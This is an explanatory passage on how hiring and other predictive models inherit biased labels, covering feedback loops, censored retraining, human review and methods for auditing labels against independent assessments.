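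Once a model is in use, engineers often check for drift by comparing recent data with older data, such as the applicants' features, the average score or the share of people recommended. If next year's 2,000 applicants resemble this year's, the model will again recommend 30% of them and the check will find no drift. The comparison can show that a model has changed, but not that it was wrong from the start.

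An improvement can trigger an alert. Suppose the women's society changes its name and the model no longer recognises it. The model now treats women as it treats men and recommends all the adequate women, so the share of applicants recommended rises from 30% to 40%. Engineers who take last year's figures as normal would look for a fault and add the new name to the model.

The employer could also monitor how its recruits perform. In the running example, all 600 do the job adequately, so men and women have the same success rate of 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels (2026)* describes measuring disparity only among accepted people as the naive approach. For example, the true positive rate is the share of able applicants whom the employer selected, but it is always 100% if the employer knows the ability only of people it selected. The paper's alternative is to predict the missing outcomes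 of rejected applicants, but the fairness measure then depends on how good those predictions are.

### Human review

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. The reviewer compares the model's recommendation with their own judgment, so the check works only if the two are independent. If the original recruiters reviewed the hypothetical model, they would agree with it about all 2,000 applicants.

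Reviewers who start without a preference may adopt the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an online résumé-screening experiment with 528 people in the United States. Each scenario presented a job and five male candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to check participants' attention. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and choose three people to interview. Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant choosing more White candidates than non-White ones, or the reverse.

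Participants first did this without AI. They then completed three more scenarios with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced in one scenario, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. For some participants the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, and for others it went against those stereotypes. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, or on the same preferences reversed. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

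| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Estimated probability that participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | Evenly split | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the bias was severe, they followed it slightly less closely but still mostly went along with it. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

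Distrusting the AI gave only partial protection. Among participants who called its recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by an average of 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when the bias contradicted it. These participants may have been alert to a familiar kind of discrimination but missed an unfamiliar one. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13 percentage points more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

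The experiment probably made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified, so following a biased recommendation did not mean choosing a less qualified one. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, whereas a recruiter who handles hundreds of vacancies has more chance to notice a pattern. The participants came from an online panel, and many had little hiring experience.

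Evidence from professional recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there could look at a list of candidates recommended by an algorithm before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified men and women were selected. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the algorithm's, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching produced the fairest lists.

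The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment saw names and memberships that signalled race. Jobindex recruiters also search for people the algorithm left out, viewing an average of about 106 CVs per job. A recruiter who only approves or vetoes a model's shortlist never sees the adequate female candidates it rejected. But Jobindex recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the job seemed, so the kind of job may account for some of the difference.

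An employer will also struggle to tell whether its reviewers are exercising independent judgment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which examines the European Union's rules on human oversight, points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the unbiased outcome. If reviewers approved 98% of recommendations, the model may be excellent, the reviewers may share its bias, or they may be clicking "approve" without reading, and the log could look the same in each case.

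### When a routine check does raise a flag

The hypothetical model passes every test because the recruiters were perfectly consistent and the society entry identifies every woman. If either condition fails, some of the model's predictions will differ from the labels, and those mismatches may mostly involve one group.

Suppose first that the recruiters hired some of the 200 adequate women at random. The model can't predict which ones, so it recommends all 200 if the recruiters hired more than half of them, and none otherwise.

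| Adequate women hired in the past | Able women the model misses | What a test against the records shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 50% | No gap |
| 80 of 200 | 50% | True positive rate of 71% for women and 100% for men |
| 120 of 200 | 0% | False positive rate of 12% for women and 0% for men |
| 200 of 200 | 0% | No gap |

The test gives identical results for complete discrimination and for none. In the second row, where the recruiters discriminated less than in the first, the test correctly detects a problem but understates it. In the third row, the model assesses everyone correctly, but the test indicates that it overrates women.

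Suppose the recruiters rejected all the adequate women, but only half of the women at each level of ability belong to the society. The model can't distinguish the 100 adequate women without the entry from the 200 adequate men. The recruiters hired all of those men, so two-thirds of this group of 300 are labelled "hired", and the model recommends everyone in it. It still rejects the 100 adequate women who have the entry. Measured against the records, its false positive rate is 12.5% for women and 0% for men. The test again counts the model's correct recommendations as errors and its 100 wrong rejections as successes. A vendor could eliminate the gap by finding a better proxy for sex, because the model would then reject the other 100 adequate women too.

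Ceccon and colleagues designed a measure to detect biased labels without outside data. It checks whether the model separates positive from negative labels better in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. It also checks whether the model ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives more reliably than disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives. The measure rose in nearly all their datasets as they changed more of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. But they changed these labels at random, which makes the remaining positives hard to predict. The hypothetical recruiters followed a rule that the model can learn, so the model separates the labels perfectly in both groups and the measure is zero. Ceccon and colleagues do not say how high a value is too high, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about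 groups that really differ.

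## What happens when a model is retrained on its own selections

A year after the hypothetical employer starts using its model, another 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, with the same mix of abilities as before. The model selects 400 men and 200 women. The employer hires all 600, and they all do the job at least adequately. The model has also rejected 200 women who could have done the job, but the employer never sees them work.

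The vendor adds the new data to the old and retrains the model. If the vendor labels everyone "hired" or "not hired", the second year's file is identical to the first, and the number of adequate women marked "not hired" in the combined data rises from 200 to 400. The vendor may instead add only the 600 recruits, since nobody has observed how the others would perform. None of these 600 new successes is an adequate woman, so the only adequate women in the combined data are still the 200 whom the recruiters rejected in the first year. With both methods, the new model applies the same two bars as the old one.

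The labels came from the recruiters in the first year and from the model in the second. A test on the second year's records compares the model with its own decisions, so a perfect score shows only that the model has not changed.

### Applicants who never enter the data

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this problem censoring. A system censors applicants with a particular set of features if, from some point on, every model it trains rejects them. It then never observes an outcome for anyone like them unless somebody intervenes. The system repeats three steps:

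1. Fit: train a model on all the labelled examples collected so far.
2. Predict: score the new applicants, along with any who have returned after an earlier rejection, and accept those above a threshold.
3. Collect: observe the outcomes of the people accepted and add them to the training data.

In the running example, the system censors the adequate women. It also censors the 1,200 men and women who can't do the job, and those rejections are correct. Chien and colleagues stress that censoring is not bad in itself. But the system collects no outcomes for the applicants it rejects, so no one can tell from its data which rejections were mistakes.

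They describe four ways in which censoring can start, mostly with examples from lending:

- The starting data may be unrepresentative. A lender that used to refuse everyone from certain neighbourhoods has no record of how they would have repaid.
- The data may be less accurate for one group. Suppose 70% of a group would succeed, but the records wrongly show 40% of those successes as failures. The recorded success rate is then 42%, and a model that accepts anyone with at least an even chance will reject the whole group.
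- The organisation may change its rules. A lender that raises its threshold during a downturn may exclude a group that had only just cleared it, and later models then have no new data on that group.
- The applicants or their data may change. If home owners no longer have to disclose that they own a home, for example, a model that relies on this information will underestimate those who leave it out.

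Chien and colleagues simulated several of these cases with artificial data in which the group at risk made up 15% of applicants. To make the starting data unrepresentative, they removed every group member who had succeeded. The resulting model rejected the whole group, and so did every model retrained after it. The table compares systems that censored the group with those that did not. The observed AUC uses the data each system collected, and the true AUC uses an unbiased sample of applicants.

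| Cause of censoring | Observed AUC, with and without censoring | True AUC, with and without censoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative starting data | 0.811 and 0.795 | 0.660 and 0.756 |
| One-time change to the approval rule | 0.790 and 0.774 | 0.638 and 0.756 |
| Shift in one feature | 0.787 and 0.756 | 0.614 and 0.756 |

In every row, the system that censored the group had a slightly higher observed AUC but was much worse. An employer that relied on observed AUC would therefore choose the wrong system each time. In the first row, the censoring system probably looked better because the starting data contain only failures from the group, so a model that ranks its members last appears to predict well.

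A larger set of simulations ran for twelve rounds, with 100 new applicants in each round. In one simulation, the censoring system approved nobody from the group. A system that started with representative data approved 58.6% of the group, compared with 33.8% of all applicants, so the people excluded were better candidates than average. These are simple models on invented data, and the gap in a real hiring system could be quite different. But the simulations show that retraining can leave a large error in place while the usual measure of accuracy looks good.

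### How retraining can enlarge a bias

The recruiters in the running example never hired an adequate woman. If they had hired some of the 200 adequate women at random, the model would select all 200 if the recruiters had hired more than half of them, and none otherwise. The bias could therefore disappear or grow.

| Adequate women hired by the recruiters | Selected by the first model | Selected after retraining | Effect on the bias |
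|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Persists |
| 80 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Grows |
| 120 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | Disappears |

In the second row, an adequate woman had a 40% chance with the recruiters and has none with the model. A test on the recruiters' records showed a warning sign, a gap in true positive rates between men and women. The gap disappears in the second year's records, where both rates are 100% because the people hired no longer include any adequate women.

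The best-known analysis of a loop that enlarges small differences comes from policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software such as PredPol, which uses crime records to predict where police should go. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the new records go back into the software.

Their mathematical model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides which area the officer visits, and then goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The probability that the next ball added is red is

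(red balls × crime rate in A) ÷ (red balls × crime rate in A + black balls × crime rate in B)

If the crime rates are equal, the officer's time should be split evenly, but it usually isn't. The long-run split is random, with probabilities that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the visits. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each area, B receives 52.4% of the new ones. Once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4%, it receives 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of the police, but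 the simulation moved towards sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but did not remove it.

The runaway happens because the urn counts the crimes found in each area without adjusting for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the software drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, the corrected urn approached the right split. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crimes at the true rate in each area, which they acknowledge is generous.

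In hiring, too, decisions determine what data come back, but whether a hiring model's skew keeps growing, as the urn's does, depends on how the model uses the data. A model that estimates the success rate of each kind of recruit divides successes by hires, so hiring more men does not in itself make men look better. A model that treats current employees as its positive examples, like the ones pymetrics built, is closer to the urn, because each man it helps to hire becomes another positive example.

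The correction does not help the adequate women in the running example. It gives more weight to places the police seldom visit, but the employer never hires an adequate woman, so there are no outcomes to weight more heavily.

Simpler methods can have the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to areas where recent crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight scenarios and generally the fairest over the 300 days, but it amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier research had found elsewhere. The equivalent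 comparison in hiring would be between a retrained model and recruiters who also learn only from the people they hire.

### Feedback loops in hiring

The employer's decisions can affect more than the model's training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five loops by what the decision changes. The paper uses hiring as an example of the first loop in the table. The other hiring examples extend its cases from lending, college admissions and online recommendations.

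| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | The employer learns only how its recruits perform |
| Sampling | Who applies | Women hear that few women get the job and stop applying |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | A rejected applicant misses the chance to gain skills |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | A rejected applicant has a gap on her résumé |
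| Outcome | The result, before anyone measures it | A recruit with a low score gets less training and performs worse |

The model loop occurs whenever an employer retrains on data that its own selections have filtered. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that adding feedback from selected cases to the training data makes that data less representative, and that adding it to the test set distorts the evaluation.

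A sampling loop can increase the effects of a bias even if the model stays the same. Suppose half of the women in the running example stop applying, whatever their ability. The model still selects 20% of women, now 100 of 500, but women's share of hires falls from a third to a fifth. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform where users left if it recommended nothing that interested them, and new users tended to resemble existing ones. One group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps.

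Applicants may also adapt to the model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated résumé screening by three language models and found that they favoured résumés written with the same model that was screening them. The paper suggests, but does not test, that repeated hiring cycles could produce a "lock-in" effect, as more applicants adopt the dominant model's style and strengthen its advantage.

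Feedback can also reduce a bias. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the underestimate disappeared as the platform updated its record of each user's interest with accurate new information. A probation period could similarly correct an employer's underestimate of a recruit with a misleading résumé, but only after the employer has hired her.

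### When the decision changes the outcome

In a medical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. This is an outcome loop if the hospital later retrains the model on the results. The example also shows that a harmful model can pass a test after deployment even when no data are missing.

In an invented example, a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, compared with 40 of the others. A model that predicts survival from tumour growth has an AUC of 0.60 on these records. The hospital then uses the model to reserve treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours. In a second group with the same mix of patients, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours survive, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours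 do. Using the model this way has led to 20 more deaths, yet its AUC has risen to 0.71 because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the one feature the model uses each have only two values. Before the model was deployed, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, so they treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. If a high prediction means a good outcome, and the treatment does not reduce anyone's chance of that outcome, then the AUC after deployment is always at least as high as before.

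A rise in the AUC doesn't show whether the model did harm. If doctors had previously treated everyone, using the model takes a useful treatment away from one group. If they had treated no one, using it gives the other group a useful treatment. The AUC rises in both cases. It can also fall because a model has done good. For example, if doctors give an effective preventive drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the predictions look worse.

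A calibration check, by contrast, would find a discrepancy, because the hospital's model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved any treatment decisions. Treatment either stayed the same for every group or changed only where it had no effect.

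Not all of this applies to hiring, because rejecting an applicant does not change her ability that day. "Harmful" in the medical result also means worse than the previous policy, whereas the hypothetical hiring model makes the same decisions as the recruiters it replaced, so its predictions of who gets hired remain perfectly calibrated.

Rejection can leave an applicant with less experience later. Chien and colleagues describe a similar trap in lending, where someone without a credit history is refused a loan and therefore can't build a credit history. They say this "catch 22" affects about 26 million Americans. A rejected job applicant could still gain experience at another employer, but her chances may be worse if both employers use the same vendor, as many did in Bommasani and colleagues' study.

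Suppose 50 of the 200 adequate women apply again after a year without relevant work and are now too out of practice to do the job. Rejecting them is now correct, although it was an error the first time. A perfectly accurate ability test would show a difference between these women and the men who were their equals a year earlier. An auditor who saw only the second year's applicants could not tell that the first rejection had caused the difference.

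### When employers' beliefs come true

Economists described a loop of this kind long before employers had hiring algorithms. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Kenneth Arrow and explains it with a model that Coate and Loury published in 1993. In their model, workers from two groups are equally able to acquire a skill, but the cost varies from person to person. Employers can't observe the skill directly, so they combine an imperfect signal, such as a test result, with their beliefs about the worker's group.

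Suppose that out of every 100 men and every 100 women, 20 would learn the skill anyway, 40 would learn it only if it improved their chances of getting the job, and 40 would never learn it. Skilled people pass the test 90% of the time and unskilled people 30% of the time. An employer believes that 60% of men and 20% of women have the skill, and it hires people who pass if it thinks they are more likely than not to be skilled.

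| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people the employer expects per 100 | 60 | 20 |
| People it expects to pass the test | 66, of whom 54 are skilled | 42, of whom 18 are skilled |
| Whether it hires those who pass | Yes | No |
| People who learn the skill | 60 | 20 |

Learning the skill raises a man's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%, so the 40 men who needed a reason to learn it do so. Learning it doesn't change a woman's chance, so the corresponding 40 women don't learn it. The employer's beliefs about both groups prove accurate. If it had believed that 60% of women were skilled, that belief would have proved accurate too.

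Coate and Loury's employer is right that women are less likely to be skilled. Perfect records of every applicant's skill, including rejected applicants, would support this belief, and a model retrained on them would still rate women lower. In self-confirming bias, by contrast, the employer is wrong about the people it rejects and lacks the data to find out. Coate and Loury's employer would be wrong to think that women are naturally less likely to be skilled, because its own hiring policy discourages them from learning. Onuchic describes the outcome as a failure of coordination. Employers and women would both be better off if employers hired women who passed and more women learned the skill, but neither side gains by changing first.

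The two problems can also occur together. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) analyse employers that underestimate a group because they have too little data on it. They point out that if workers can choose whether to invest in their skills, this underestimate will discourage the group from investing and make the inequality worse.

### When the bias corrects itself

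Komiyama and Noda's main results concern when such a mistake lasts. In their model, employers take turns hiring one person each. They are unprejudiced and share records of how earlier recruits performed. Applicants come from two equally skilled groups, but the employers don't know the groups are equal, and they estimate separately for each group how an applicant's characteristics relate to skill. A few unlucky hires early on can make one group look less skilled than it is.

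If each employer chooses between one applicant from each group, the mistake tends to correct itself. Applicants vary, so sooner or later an employer meets a weak applicant from the favoured group and hires the other one, whose performance improves the estimate. Komiyama and Noda measure the loss from mistakes as the skill employers miss out on by not hiring the best applicant. They prove that the expected total loss grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of hires. After 100 times as many hires, the limit on the total loss is only about ten times as high, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

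The result changes when one group is a small minority of applicants. With many majority applicants for each opening, at least one usually beats an underestimated minority applicant. Komiyama and Noda prove that there is then a substantial chance that employers never hire from the minority again. Over a series of 1,000 hires, ten majority applicants for every minority applicant at each opening is enough for the theorem to apply.

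Random variation can lead a model to select a few people it would normally reject. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that learned users' interests only from the items it recommended to them. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the group that received most of the recommendations but stayed poor much longer for the other group. The predictions for that second group eventually improved because noise in the data led the platform to make a few recommendations to them as well. An employer could create such exceptions deliberately by selecting some rejected applicants at random.

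Whether an employer corrects its bias can also depend on whether it learns from successes or failures. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can employ one of two workers and initially thinks slightly better of one. In some jobs, such as scientific research, the firm learns from successes. If the favoured worker has none, the firm's opinion of that worker soon falls to the level of the other, and it begins to treat them alike. In other jobs, such as flying a plane, the firm learns from failures. As long as the favoured worker avoids one, the firm's opinion of that worker rises and the other never gets a chance, so a tiny initial difference can lead to very different careers. The hypothetical employer resembles the firm in this second case, since all 600 of its recruits do the job adequately and it has no reason to look elsewhere.

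Suppose, however, that in the second year the employer needs 700 people. The model recommends only 600 and gives the other 1,400 the same low score, so the employer picks 100 of them at random. About 14 will be adequate women, who will all succeed in the job, and the rest will fail. If the vendor adds these results to the old file, it will contain 14 adequate women marked as successes and at least 200 marked "not hired", and the retrained model will still reject women like them. If the vendor discards the hiring decisions and trains only on the performance of people who were hired, every adequate woman in the file will be a success, and the model can learn from the failures where the true bar is. The next year, it will recommend all 200 adequate women.

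## Checking the recorded outcomes against an independent measure

The hypothetical employer found adequate women among its applicants by accident, when it needed 100 extra people and picked them at random. An auditor can search for such applicants by having new assessors judge a sample of the old applications and comparing their verdicts with the labels. The auditor needs the training file and the original applications, so the employer or vendor has to cooperate.

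### What the label records

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises auditors to begin by writing down what the algorithm ought to predict (the ideal target) and what it does predict (the actual target). The actual target can be hard to find. In one example, a health team describes its software as a "risk engine", and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs. The playbook also mentions a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for recruits, although the job required strength rather than size.

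The auditor of a hiring model also needs to know who assigned the label and which applicants don't have one. For the hypothetical employer, the answers might look like this:

| Label | Who decides it | Who has no label |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | Recruiters | Nobody |
| Rated a strong performer | Supervisors | The 1,400 rejected applicants |
| Promoted within three years | Managers, if a post is free | The 1,400 and recent recruits |
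| Still employed after two years | The employee and the employer | The 1,400 and recent recruits |

If the file contains a performance label for a rejected applicant, someone has filled in a blank, probably with a zero.

### Reassessing a sample

The auditor divides the file by group and label and draws a random sample from each part, for example 100 hired men, 100 rejected men, 100 hired women and 100 rejected women. A single random sample from the whole file could include too few people with the rarer label. At the company Li and colleagues studied, where recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé, a random sample of 200 would include only about ten people who got further.

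In the running example, accurate assessors would find that all the hired men and women could do the job and that none of the rejected men could. They would find that 25 of the 100 rejected women could do it, on average, because 200 of the 800 women the recruiters rejected were adequate.

To estimate the error rate for all the women, the auditor has to weight these results. The assessors disagree with 25 of the 200 labels they check for women, or 12.5%, but the recruiters wrongly rejected 20% of all the women. The unweighted figure is too low because the sample includes half of the hired women and only an eighth of the rejected ones.

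The number of able women in a sample also varies by chance. A sample of 100 rejected women would usually contain between 17 and 33 able ones, but a sample of ten would have about a 1 in 18 chance of containing none.

The rejected men show how much of the disagreement comes from the assessors' mistakes. Suppose the assessors misjudge 10% of able applicants and 10% of unable ones, whatever their sex. They would then call 30 of the rejected women able, which overstates the problem, but also 10 of the rejected men. The difference of 20 is smaller than the true difference of 25, so random mistakes by assessors make the bias look milder than it is.

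### Keeping the assessors blind

The assessors should not see the recruiters' decisions, since people tend to follow a recommendation they can see, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. They should not know the applicants' sex either, but this is harder to arrange. After Isley and colleagues redacted names, pronouns and similar cues from applications, a model could still often predict the applicant's gender. An auditor can test the blinding by asking the assessors to guess each applicant's sex afterwards, and the redaction has failed if they do much better than chance.

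*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* includes a small blind rating exercise, though it hid who had written each résumé rather than the applicant's group. Annotators compared 30 pairs of résumés without knowing which came from a person and which from a language model. The researchers randomized the order within each pair and added two extra pairs to check that the annotators were paying attention.

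Comparing applicants in pairs can also reduce the effect of some assessors being harsher than others. For *RecruitView* (2025), a dataset for research on personality and interview performance, clinical psychologists made such comparisons instead of giving absolute ratings, and a statistical model converted their choices into scores. Paired comparisons only rank applicants, so a hiring auditor would have to include some recruits known to have done the job adequately, to show which ranks meet the standard. Pairing also doesn't correct a preference that all the assessors share.

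### Measuring the recruiters' bar

Real recruiters make mistakes about both men and women, so an auditor will usually find some disagreement in every part of the sample. Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to test whether people who label data apply a stricter standard to one group. In their example, people decide whether social media posts break a rule against bullying. Experts in the rule judge some of the same posts, and the method treats the experts' verdicts as the truth.

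Applied to hiring, the theory assumes that each application gives the recruiter an overall impression, which can be represented as a number. For unable applicants, the impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0. For able applicants, they follow a curve of the same width centred on a higher number, d′. The recruiter hires everyone whose impression is above a threshold, t. Then

share of unable applicants hired = 1 − Φ(t)

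share of able applicants rejected = Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The reassessment provides estimates of both shares, from which the auditor can calculate t and d′. If p is the proportion of the group that is able, the probability that a borderline recruit is able is

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′)]

This probability is the recruiters' real bar. The table gives an invented example in which men and women are equally able.

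| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are able | 40% | 40% |
| Unable applicants hired | 16% | 7% |
| Able applicants rejected | 16% | 31% |
| t | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability that a borderline recruit is able | 40% | 64% |

The recruiters tell able from unable applicants equally well in both groups, since d′ is the same. But they accept a man if he is at least 40% likely to be able, whereas a woman has to be at least 64% likely.

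Bakalar and colleagues prefer this method to comparing error rates because easy cases distort error rates. Suppose that for every 600 unable men in the example, another 600 obviously unsuitable men apply, and the recruiters reject them all. The share of unable men hired then falls from 16% to 8%, close to the women's 7%, though the recruiters' standard has not changed. The estimated bar for men moves much less, from 40% to 35%.

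Bakalar and colleagues warn that the method gives wrong estimates if cases fall into three distinct types, such as clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous. Ability in the running example falls into three types in this way. If d′ is low for women, the auditor also can't tell whether their applications were harder to judge or the recruiters rushed them. Rushing them could itself be a form of bias.

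### When the new labels are wrong

A careless reassessment can make a disparity appear where none exists. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 Indian students who spoke English as a second language. They hired freelancers to transcribe the recordings and counted each difference between the software's transcript and the human one as an error by the software.

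When scored against the original human transcripts, the software seemed to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones. The transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to, so the software was marked wrong where it had transcribed the students' mistakes accurately. The gap disappeared after the research team revised the transcripts twice, first to undo these corrections and then to add missing details such as filler words and half-spoken words.

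This error is opposite in direction to the one in the running example, where biased labels hide a real disparity. A hiring auditor could make a similar mistake if, for instance, the assessors worked from interview summaries that someone had tidied up for only one group. A second team should therefore check part of the reassessment against the original material, though Mishra and Gorana note that careful checking is expensive.

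### Comparing candidate labels

An auditor with an independent measure of ability can also use it to compare the labels a vendor might have chosen. The hypothetical employer has four such labels for its 600 recruits. The last two columns of the table compare only strong men with strong women.

| Label | All men hired | All women hired | Strong men | Strong women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a strong performer | 55% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
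| Promoted within three years | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Still employed after two years | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Met output target | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model whose only input is the society entry would learn from the first two columns of figures. It would favour women if the vendor trained it on ratings or output, men if on length of service, and neither sex if on promotions. A model that also had the ability score would compare women with men who have the same score, and would favour men if trained on any label except output.

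The overall difference in outcomes between the men and women hired is a poor guide to whether a measure is fair. The recruiters held women to a higher standard, so the women they hired are stronger on average and should do better. Promotion therefore disadvantages women even though it looks neutral. Output treats equally strong people equally, and its gap of 20 percentage points in women's favour reflects the higher standard they met to be hired.

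An audit has to compare the "hired" label among applicants, because every recruit has it. All the able men who applied were hired, but only half of the able women were.

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) discusses earlier research showing that the choice of label can widen or narrow the gap in selection rates between groups. Vendors can also combine several labels into one. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which describes a tool for demonstrating these effects, suggests asking several managers which employees are good, or using measures such as sales and years to promotion. Weighting these opinions or measures differently produces a different label. An employer can use this freedom to look for a fairer label or to pick whichever one gives acceptable figures, so an auditor should ask which alternatives the vendor tried.

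The label also affects how much a model adds to human judgment. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) analyses algorithms that shortlist candidates for a hiring manager. Training on managers' evaluations makes the algorithm agree with them as closely as possible. If the algorithm must select equally from different groups, this agreement reduces the benefit to diversity. In the paper's model, when two algorithms predict quality equally well, the one that agrees less with the manager leads to better and more diverse hires.

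### The health-cost study

The best-known audit of a label comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the software that Bakalar and colleagues mention, which predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

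The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They first checked the scores against the label and found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

They then replaced cost with a count of each patient's active chronic illnesses. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those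 who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
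| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill patients, but the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled from the first model to the last. A developer that compared only predictive performance could have chosen any of the three without noticing this difference.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

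The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

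Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that hiring algorithms have the same problem when they predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings. But an employer would find the audit harder to copy. The hospital had health records for patients whether or not they entered the programme, while an employer has performance records only for the people it hired and has to create an independent measure for everyone else.

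### Looking for errors without new labels

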